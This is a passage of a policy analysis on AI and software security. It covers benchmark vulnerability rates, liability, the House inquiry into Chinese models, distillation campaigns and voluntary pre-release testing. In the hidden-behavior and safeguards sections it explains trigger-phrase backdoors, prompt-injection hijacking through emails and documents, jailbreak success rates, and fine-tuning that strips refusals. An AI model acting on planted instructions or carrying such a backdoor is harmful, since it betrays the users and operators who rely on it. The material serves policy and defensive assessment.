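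| Agents with security guidance (60% fewer) | 14,000 | 5.2% | 728 |
| Rate needed to stay level | 14,000 | 1.4% | 200 |

The agents in the second row are safer per change than the people in the first, but they produce nine times as many vulnerable changes. If the number of changes rises fourteenfold, the share that are vulnerable has to fall by about 93% to keep the total constant, whatever the starting rate, so Corridor's 60% reduction would be far too small.

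This probably overstates the danger to critical infrastructure. Much of the new code is likely to be in prototypes and hobby projects that no hospital or utility will run, and some of it replaces older code that was also flawed. The table also doesn't adjust for the size of changes. An agent's change may be much longer than a person's, in which case agents could write safer code per line and still produce more flawed changes.

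Human review is harder to scale. Cable predicted in his talk that AI would review most new code within six to twelve months, because companies would not tolerate waiting for human reviewers.

### The benchmarks behind "roughly a third"

Cable testified that even the best models introduce vulnerabilities "roughly a third of the time" in academic benchmarks. In his talk he named BaxBench, which researchers at ETH Zurich and UC Berkeley released in 2025, and gave a range of 20 to 40%. In each of BaxBench's 392 tasks, a model builds the server side of a web application from a specification. The researchers check that the application works and then attack it with real exploits.

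*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites a published BaxBench result in which 56.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's applications were both working and secure. The other 44% include applications that didn't work, so that figure is not a vulnerability rate. Farinha also ran 28 of the tasks with the same model. Twenty-six applications worked, and exploits succeeded against nine of those, or 35%. This is probably the kind of measurement Cable had in mind. The 35% rate could be too low, since each BaxBench scenario has only one to four security tests.

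Newer benchmarks give worse results. For LSCBench (October 2026), Wu and colleagues removed the code affected by each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked an agent to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, without mentioning security. Five of the six models produced working code on about 90% of the tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was also secure on only 25.1%. Roughly seven in ten of its working solutions therefore failed the security tests. An earlier benchmark, SecureVibeBench (2025), had a similar top score.

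| Benchmark | What the agent or model has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench (2025) | Build 392 web application back ends | 56.1% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| *SecureVibeBench* (2025) | Complete 105 C and C++ tasks based on real vulnerabilities | 23.8% (best agent) |
| LSCBench (2026) | Rewrite missing code in 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities | 25.1% (Claude Fable 5) |

The two lower scores come from places where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favored the harder cases. These scores measure how agents perform at dangerous spots, not how often everyday code is flawed. Several of the LSCBench researchers work for Alibaba, which makes one of the tested models and used it to help write the tests. That model ranked in the middle, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

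Studies using other methods report different rates. *Broken by Default* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of outputs across 500 prompts and seven models, several of them fairly old. Researchers also disagree about the trend. Sun and colleagues write that newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities, while *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study that found no improvement in newer and larger models. "A third" is a fair summary of BaxBench, but Congress shouldn't treat it as the rate for AI-written software in general.

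### Corridor's 13% and 60%

Cable said that 13% of agent-made code changes in Corridor's data contain vulnerabilities. He gave no sample size and did not explain what Corridor counts as a vulnerability. The data presumably come from companies that were already worried enough to buy a security product.

Outside studies give some idea of whether 13% is plausible. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at changes that agents had submitted to software projects and that drew no discussion. Of these, 98.5% left the project's number of vulnerabilities unchanged. This figure is hard to compare with 13% because it may include changes that fixed one flaw and added another.

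Some evidence supports Cable's view that agents are safer than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code submitted by agents and humans and found no type of weakness that was more common in the agents' code overall. Agents left passwords or keys in 0.9% of their submissions, compared with 2.2% for humans, but the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%. However, *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) states that agents often write more bugs and security issues than humans, although its own experiment did not measure this.

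Cable's most important number for policy is the 60% reduction in vulnerabilities that he said Corridor's customers see when an agent gets the right context at the planning stage. In the closest outside test, Farinha gave the model a list of security requirements before it wrote any code. The share of working applications that an exploit could break fell from 35% to 14%, a reduction of about 59%.

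That is very close to Cable's figure, but the sample was tiny and Farinha was testing a tool he had designed himself. The requirements also reduced the number of working applications from 26 to 21, so the number that both worked and resisted attack rose only from 17 to 18. One application would not start because the benchmark had supplied a secret key of only 11 characters, and another rejected the test's five-character password. A real customer might want both safeguards, but two other applications failed because of plain coding errors.

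Simply asking for secure code may make some models' output more secure. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence requesting secure code to each task, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro barely improved. Even with the reminder, every model they retested still failed on most tasks.

Cable's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt the exact size of his numbers, but a weaker reason to dismiss the problem. He argued for secure by design at CISA before he had a product to sell, and the newest independent benchmark is more alarming than his testimony. His interest matters most when considering the remedy. A law requiring contractors to buy a particular type of guardrail would create a market for companies like Corridor, while one requiring a security result would let contractors use whatever worked, whether a free reminder, a second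 model or a commercial product.

### Federal purchasing and CISA's voluntary pledge

The government has already tried attaching security conditions to its software purchases. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to obtain written statements from software makers confirming that they followed secure development practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to prepare a rule that would require contractors to support those statements with evidence. President Trump dropped that plan in June 2025. In January 2026 OMB also withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide what assurance it needed. Cable was therefore asking Congress to write into law a stronger version of a policy the administration had abandoned earlier that year.

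OMB objected that the paperwork put compliance ahead of real security. A signed statement about a company's process is weak evidence of how secure its code is, and small contractors may struggle with the cost of producing one. Farinha suggests measuring what share of the applicable security requirements a program meets, with references linking each requirement to the code that implements it. In his experiment, 27 of 28 generated files included such references. A purchasing officer could have someone spot-check them, although a reference only shows that the agent attempted the safeguard.

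CISA published its secure-by-design principles in 2023 and launched a voluntary pledge in May 2024. Software companies that signed it promised to show progress within a year on goals such as eliminating whole classes of vulnerability, but CISA had no power to penalize those that broke the pledge. A House Committee on Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on the initiative that December. Cable left CISA a month later, and CyberScoop reported his view that the initiative had led to tangible changes. The agency has since lost much of its staff.

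Cable told Ogles that critical infrastructure operators could push software vendors harder themselves, an approach CISA called "secure by demand." This might work for a large bank, but a rural water utility that depends on a single supplier has very little leverage.

### Liability for software makers

Cable's spoken recommendations did not include making software companies liable for harm caused by flaws in their products. American software licenses usually disclaim responsibility for defects, and courts often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses. Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a law to limit those disclaimers, with protection from lawsuits for companies that follow secure practices, but Congress has not passed one. A European Union directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. It applies to products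 that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

If a vendor sells a hospital a program with a flaw that an AI coding agent wrote, the hospital could sue the vendor or the company behind the agent. Suing the vendor first makes more sense, because the vendor decided to ship the code and could have tested it. The vendor could then try to recover some of the cost from the AI company under their contract.

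The benchmark results would matter in such a case. Adding a security reminder takes almost no effort, and agents can often find flaws in their own code when asked. A vendor that neither added a reminder nor had its agent check its code would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care. However, many flaws remain even after a reminder, so a rule that held vendors liable regardless of care would also punish responsible vendors and could ruin small ones. The legal protection in Biden's proposal was meant to address this problem.

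Liability for AI systems that defend infrastructure is just as unclear. Representative Delia Ramirez asked at the hearing who would be responsible if an autonomous system protecting a city's water supply wrongly shut off access and caused a failure. Matthew Guariglia of EFF said he did not know who would be responsible under current law and was not sure what recourse residents would have, according to Hendrix's transcript.

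### Paying for safer open-source software

Liability is a poor fit for open-source software because many of its maintainers are unpaid. The EU directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Cable instead urged Congress to pass the Securing Open Source Software Act. Senators first introduced it in 2022, after a flaw in the widely used Log4j library exposed systems around the world, but it did not become law in that Congress or the next. The bill would direct CISA to assess the open-source components that federal agencies use and to hire people with open-source expertise. This would help the government find weaknesses in the software it uses, but the bill would not pay maintainers to fix them.

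Cable's multibillion-dollar nonprofit was only a proposal when he testified. The closest federal effort he mentioned was TRACTOR, a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aims to translate C code into Rust. Rust is a memory-safe language, so it blocks most errors like the oversized password described earlier. Cable cited estimates that memory-safe languages could prevent 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities in products written in memory-unsafe languages.

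He also said that AI had cut the cost of a major security rewrite from millions of dollars to thousands. If he is right, $2 billion would pay for 200,000 rewrites at $10,000 each, which raises the question of why the nonprofit would need billions. Most of the money would presumably go to testing the new code and maintaining it for years, since AI has not cut those costs nearly as much.

Rewriting code can also create problems for those who depend on the old version. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* examined 7,191 code submissions by agents and found that 3.45% of those adding new code broke compatibility with existing software, compared with 7.40% for humans. When agents restructured existing code, the rate rose to 6.72%. A break in a library that thousands of products use could cause outages at hospitals or utilities.

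Maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of flaws found with Claude, would have the extra work of checking a large AI-written replacement, perhaps in a language they don't know well. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects often accept agents' security patches that contain flaws of their own, which suggests that reviewers are already missing problems. Cable's plan includes money for maintenance, but it would work better if maintainers could use some of it to hire reviewers and refuse a rewrite they didn't want.

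Writing only new code in a safer language would cost less. Google did this with Android, and memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of the system's reported serious vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, according to the annotated version of Cable's talk. Google cautioned that the change of language may not explain the whole drop. The approach also leaves the old code in place, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that agents will keep copying its flaws.

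## The House investigation of Chinese AI models in American software

On March 19, 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, a new model for its AI coding tool Cursor, without naming the model it had built on. Within hours, an independent developer spotted an internal label in Cursor's network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anysphere then confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss." At the time, Cursor had over a million daily users and customers in more than half of the Fortune 500, according to a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) sent Anysphere on April 29.

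On the same day, the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in American products by writing to Airbnb. They extended it to DoorDash in July and published their report on November 20.

The cybersecurity subcommittee of Garbarino's committee had already held a hearing on Chinese AI, robotics and autonomous machines on March 17. According to a committee press release quoted in the letter to Airbnb from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), witnesses warned that such technologies could expose operational data and allow "persistent access to critical infrastructure systems." This is a plausible worry about a robot that stays connected to its manufacturer, but it applies less clearly to a model that an American company has downloaded and runs on its own servers.

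### What the chairmen asked and what the companies answered

Both April letters requested documents by May 13 and an in-person briefing by May 20. Neither was a subpoena.

| Subject | Requests to Airbnb | Requests to Anysphere |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Every Chinese model in use or under test, its purpose and where it runs; comparisons with other models | The reasons for choosing Kimi K2.5 and the alternatives considered |
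| Security | Tests of the models before use; audits for backdoors, or internal discussions about not doing one | Any audit or attack test of a Chinese model, or the reasons for not doing one |
| Data | The path of customer data to any model provider, and the monthly volume that Chinese models processed | The path of users' code from collection to deletion, and contracts with every company handling it |
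| Chinese companies | Communications with model providers | Any partnership, license or financial transaction |
| Origin | Any assessment of whether the models were trained through distillation | Internal discussions about when to tell customers, and plans to disclose every model's origin |

All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb said it ran customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive had already said publicly that the company used Qwen because it was "fast and cheap."

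DoorDash reported that its engineers had tried models from at least six Chinese companies. It had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but DoorDash could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

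Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees' account of Composer 2 relies on Anysphere's technical report and press coverage. The blog read about 20 pages of the committees' 50-page report and found no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken the law. None of the three operates infrastructure, so the case studies show how easily Chinese models spread through American business but provide little evidence about power plants or hospitals. Cursor is the most relevant to infrastructure because programmers in those sectors may use it.

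Chinese models are hard to track because a free download leaves no contract or invoice for an investigator to find. The report instead gives their share of downloads from the leading open-model repository, which was 41% over the past year. Downloads are a poor guide to use, since an engineer may try a model once and drop it. The chairmen's April letter to Anysphere had relied on a weaker figure, from a post on the blogging site Medium, that Chinese models handled 30% of global AI workloads.

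### How a downloaded model enters a product

The developer of an open-weight model uploads its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, to a public repository such as Hugging Face. An engineer at an American company downloads them, runs the model on a server and compares it with competing models on the company's own tasks. If the model does well, the company usually trains it further on its own data, such as old customer support conversations. Anysphere went further with Kimi K2.5, giving it much more training and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

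The company then runs the modified model on its own machines or pays a hosting firm to run it. It adds instructions, connects the model to its databases and sells the result under its own brand. A customer may build that product into another one, whose sellers may not know which model it uses.

The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese AI models in American software to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through rural phone networks. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove that equipment. In the foreword to their report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue that AI models are harder to trace than radios because anyone can modify and rename them. That is true, but software can be easier to replace than a radio on a tower. DoorDash's answers suggest that removal would be slow only where a company has built a larger system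 around a particular model.

### Where the data goes

The risk of sending data to China depends mostly on who runs the model. If a company uses a Chinese model through the developer's online service, every prompt goes to that developer. The chairmen's letter to Airbnb points out that Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and that small pieces of information can add up to a detailed picture of a business and its security.

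Downloaded weights cannot send data anywhere on their own. The committees acknowledge that hosting a model on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China, IANS reports. Some risk remains if a company uses the model as an agent with access to email or the web, because the agent could leak data if an attacker hijacked it or it had a hidden flaw. But a rule that treated Airbnb's American servers like a connection to a server in Beijing would not account for the most important difference between them, which is how likely user data is to go straight to China.

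### Hidden behavior and hijacking

A downloaded model keeps the effects of its training, including any censorship or deliberate flaws. The best evidence of hidden behavior cited in the letters comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek models were significantly more likely to write insecure code when a prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. Few programmers at a water utility would use such terms, so their ordinary tests would probably never reveal the problem. CrowdStrike's finding does not show that anyone created the flaw on purpose.

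The letter to Airbnb claims that Qwen has "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same censorship rules apply to Alibaba. This is a guess about one company's model based on tests of another's. Someone could check it fairly easily by giving Qwen matched coding tasks with and without the sensitive terms.

A backdoor would be more serious. In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally until a secret phrase appears in its input, and then, for example, to leave a gap in a login check. The letters asked both companies whether they had looked for backdoors, but neither letter cites a case of one in a Chinese model. A search that finds no backdoor is only weak evidence that none exists, because a tester who does not know the phrase may never trigger it.

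CAISI's evaluations cover other dangers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and ran it on its own cloud servers, much as Airbnb runs Qwen. CAISI tested the model's abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but did not test for backdoors. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads.

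None of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also held up better than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system had tailored to it, though not as well as closed American models. For a company whose assistant reads messages from strangers, resistance to hijacking matters more than whether the model will explain how to write malware.

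The GLM-5.2 result also makes it harder to generalize about Chinese models. The chairmen's letter to Airbnb cited an older CAISI test in which DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious prompts when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for similar American models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, refused most malicious questions about hacking even when testers used such techniques. A government buyer would therefore learn more from testing the specific model and version than from knowing its country of origin. Backdoors are an exception, because there is no good test for them and the buyer has to rely on trust in the developer.

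### How distillation works at scale

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Companies often legitimately distill their own models, but American labs prohibit competitors from distilling theirs.

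In February 2026, American labs told Congress that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with their models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so many could probably pass for ordinary customers' accounts. The labs said the companies had hidden their locations with commercial proxy networks and replaced banned accounts within hours. One company redirected half its traffic to a new American model within a day of the model's release.

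The NSA, CISA and FBI have since described the same practices in a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The advisory describes a gray market of "transfer stations," which relay requests from users American companies block, and software that automatically switches routes when a company cuts one off. Developers also share premium subscriptions, which cost less than paying for each request.

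The agencies recommend that American companies look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also recommend that companies give subtly altered answers to suspected distillers and share their findings with each other. Antitrust law may limit that sharing, and altered answers could harm customers wrongly flagged as distillers.

The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is strong. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. Scale and sophistication show heavy use of American outputs, but not how good the Chinese models would have been without them. The advisory also seems to contain errors. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of models by mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

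Distillation matters for cybersecurity because coding and hacking skills are closely related, so a model that learns to program better will probably also learn to write better exploits. According to the agencies, Moonshot had targeted American models' software engineering abilities and trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies do not list hacking among the targeted abilities. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

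### Why removable safeguards matter

An American lab can protect a closed model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, running separate software that blocks harmful answers, and closing the accounts of suspicious users. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces only the model's own refusals, and can remove those with further training. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees' report describes how such training cut refusals by Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

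An attacker often does not need to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious questions but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building an exploit from a vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it. It probably accepted the tasks because legitimate security researchers make similar requests. Attackers also build exploits this way in the days after a software maker publishes a patch.

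*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders a little time to prepare but did nothing to stop later users from removing the safeguards.

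The chairmen argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind American ones in cybersecurity. Independent estimates still put them several months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap is narrowing, but for a hospital it may matter more that even a model seven months behind the frontier is good at hacking, and that its developer cannot withdraw it once the weights are released.

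As an example of the danger, the chairmen cite breaches of several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. According to press reports cited in the foreword, the attacker used a Chinese open-source AI security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a good reason to worry about powerful open-weight models, but a poor argument against Airbnb's use of Qwen, because a criminal can download DeepSeek whether or not any American company uses it.

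### Federal contracts and critical infrastructure

The report makes 12 recommendations. The strictest would keep models developed in China out of federal systems and the work of federal contractors, with waivers only in narrow cases. It would also keep them out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Others would create an "AI bill of materials," which lists the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. The chairmen also want the government to test Chinese models systematically, penalize illicit distillation and examine American firms' sales of training data to Chinese labs.

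The bill of materials should come first, because a contractor cannot obey a ban without knowing what is in its software. A defense supplier whose programmers used Composer 2 on its release day would have had no reason to suspect that it was built on a Chinese model. Congress could require software vendors to name the base model and tell customers when it changes. This would cost little and would also help when someone finds a flaw in a popular model, Chinese or American.

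The federal government could change its contracts fairly quickly. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued AI contract terms in October that took effect before formal rulemaking. The agency could probably use the same approach to ask vendors about their models' origins. A government-wide ban would be harder to undo if Congress passed it as a law, since a later administration could drop a contract term.

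The restriction would be harder to apply to infrastructure, because CISA cannot command private utilities and the sector regulators would have to act separately. Someone would also have to define "high-risk." A Chinese model that summarizes a water company's billing calls poses little danger to the water supply, but one that recommends chemical doses could hurt people if it had a hidden flaw. The restriction makes most sense for uses like chemical dosing, where the harm could be severe and a more trusted model is worth the extra cost.

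As of early December 2026, the recommendations have no legal force. The two chairmen could introduce bills, but this Congress has only until early January to pass them.

### The shortage of American open-weight models

Companies choose Chinese models for practical reasons. Jack Cable told the House subcommittee in June that Chinese models "offer the best performance" among those a company can download and adapt, and that the United States had no frontier open-weight model (House Homeland Security Committee, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership*, 2026). Companies can rent closed American models, but they usually pay for each use and have less freedom to modify them.

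The chairmen largely agree with Cable. According to Bot Mutiny, their report cites a ranking in which the best American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese models. They recommend a national initiative to build competitive American open-weight models. They also argue that Chinese developers can keep prices low partly because state funds and subsidized computing help cover their losses. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep running a version it had already downloaded but might lose access to better ones later.

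The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese government leverage even if officials in Beijing do nothing to exploit it. Critics see the investigation as economic protectionism. After the letter to DoorDash, Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in the outcome, but the point about costs is reasonable, since Airbnb and DoorDash would presumably already use something else if it were as good and as cheap.

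The case for restriction is strongest in federal work and the most sensitive infrastructure functions, where buyers can pay more for closed American models. Extending restrictions to ordinary business software before an American alternative exists would raise costs for many companies to reduce a data risk that most of them can already limit by running the models on servers they control.

An American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China, but it could still be misused. Cable wants American models to include safeguards, yet CAISI warns that people who run any open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. If Congress pays for a model that matches the best Chinese ones at coding, criminals will be able to download that too. The initiative would therefore need to limit the hacking ability of any model whose weights are released, and the chairmen would have to persuade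 companies to accept a model that might be weaker than its Chinese rivals.

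## Voluntary testing of frontier models and the Senate's demands for more

On June 2, 2026, two days before the House hearing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bars using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

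The Commerce Department already ran a smaller testing program through CAISI. The agency had voluntary agreements with major developers to check models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give CAISI early access. Trump's order added a classified test of hacking ability and a head start for defenders.

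### How the order works

A developer training a model that it expects to be good at hacking can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model." Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners," who get the model next, and the developer can then release it to everyone else.

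The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, not when the public does. The order sets no minimum length for the partner stage. That stage matters more to a hospital or utility than the 30 days do, because the partners are supposed to find and fix flaws in widely used products. If a developer gave its partners only a week, instead of the 90 days that open-source maintainers usually get, most of the patches would come too late.

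The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Designs the benchmark and framework with the NSA and CISA; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws with them |
| Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) | Acts through the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered |
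| Homeland Security | Acts through CISA, which advises on that decision and helps small operators get defensive tools |
| Commerce | Advises on the design through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body |
| National cyber director | Advises on both the design and the decision |
| Attorney General | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

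The order does not name CAISI, even though it had the most experience testing models with developers. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, but giving it early access raises Matthew Guariglia's concern about secret zero-days. The order limits use of the models only in general terms.

A developer might also have reason to distrust the Department of War. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved in March to remove Anthropic from military workflows after a dispute over safety guardrails in its contracts. The NSA continued to work with the company.

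Officials can share test results with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate," but they don't have to tell infrastructure operators or their regulators. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital could therefore receive such a model for its own defense without learning what the government found when it tested the next model.

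The order also leaves open who is responsible for an autonomous intrusion. Its section on prosecutions covers anyone "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data," which assumes that a person is using the agent to break the law.

### What the agencies have delivered

CISA issued its new patching deadlines for civilian agencies on June 10, well within the 30 days the order allowed. The clearinghouse was due by July 2. In mid-July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share vulnerabilities found by advanced models and coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group will have many flaws to address, since Anthropic has reported a backlog of unpatched ones.

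The testing framework was due by August 1. An official told Axios that it was "complete by the deadline," but the White House would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, officials went over it with a small group of companies.

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes those meetings, citing people briefed on them. During the government's 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would review it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

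The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk." It excludes open-weight models.

This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. Developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models. The exclusion may help American developers compete with Chinese ones, and it spares smaller companies some paperwork. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

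Secrecy also discourages companies from joining a voluntary program. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Classifying the benchmark makes sense, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, but the deadlines, legal protections and rules for choosing partners would reveal very little to them. The order does not require the framework to stay secret, but on September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished.

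### What a company risks by staying out

The order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses a test, but the government has other ways to restrict a model. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI was more accommodating two weeks later, agreeing to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and telling the government who they were. By July 8, the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The center, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of Trump, nonetheless acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity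 Order* (2026), had already described the order as "voluntary in form" with substantial government machinery behind it.

The June events support part of this argument. They show that the government can stop a release, and OpenAI had good reason to take the government's request seriously after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The events do not show that the government punishes companies for staying out of the testing program, because the framework did not exist yet. There is also no evidence that taking the test protects a company from later export controls.

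Members of both parties objected to how the government had handled Anthropic. On June 18, two House Democrats and two Republicans asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Five Senate Democrats sent nine questions to six senior officials on August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how a company could appeal, whether outside experts could help with testing, and how officials would distinguish a fixable jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

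The senators asked what law permits officials to request changes to a developer's model, formally or informally, while raising the possibility of export controls. They also asked how the government records these requests. This may be the most important question in the letter, because officials could make such requests by phone and leave Congress with nothing to examine.

The senators also warned that sudden restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, noting that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order. The price rise is weak evidence of such a shift, since investors could have had other reasons to buy. But a hospital that built its defenses around Fable 5 would have lost them for 18 days. The senators asked the administration to provide an unclassified answer within 30 days and to work with Congress on a public framework set in law.

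### The argument between Magaziner and Cable

Representative Seth Magaziner had argued for compulsory testing at the June hearing, two days after the order. He welcomed the order but thought it left the country "crossing our fingers" that every developer would cooperate, according to Hendrix's transcript. He said another company might sell a model like Mythos to the highest bidder, or to Vladimir Putin.

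Jack Cable, the head of Corridor, was glad that the White House had chosen a voluntary approach. He argued that defenders gain more from wide access to the best models than from restrictions, because access lets them fix their systems before attackers strike. When Magaziner pressed him on the highest bidder, Cable pointed out that open-weight models, which adversaries could already use, lag only briefly behind the best ones.

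Cable's reply explains why a delay has limited value, but it doesn't answer Magaziner's question about a company that gives attackers a better model than anyone else has. In that case, even a head start of a couple of months would matter, as the banks' experience with Mythos suggests. Export controls could stop a sale to Russia if officials knew about the model in time, but a developer planning such a sale would be the least likely to volunteer for a test.

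Representative Delia Ramirez went further than Magaziner, rejecting voluntary pledges altogether. She wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release. She pointed to an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and urged Congress not to undermine state laws. Sandra Joyce of Google praised the order and said AI was too important not to regulate, but did not say whether testing should be compulsory.

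Magaziner also asked which department should run the tests. He understood that Treasury had the main role under the order and had heard of draft legislation that would give the job to Commerce. He added that Representative Michael McCaul had reminded members the day before that Congress had envisioned a similar role for CISA when it created the agency.

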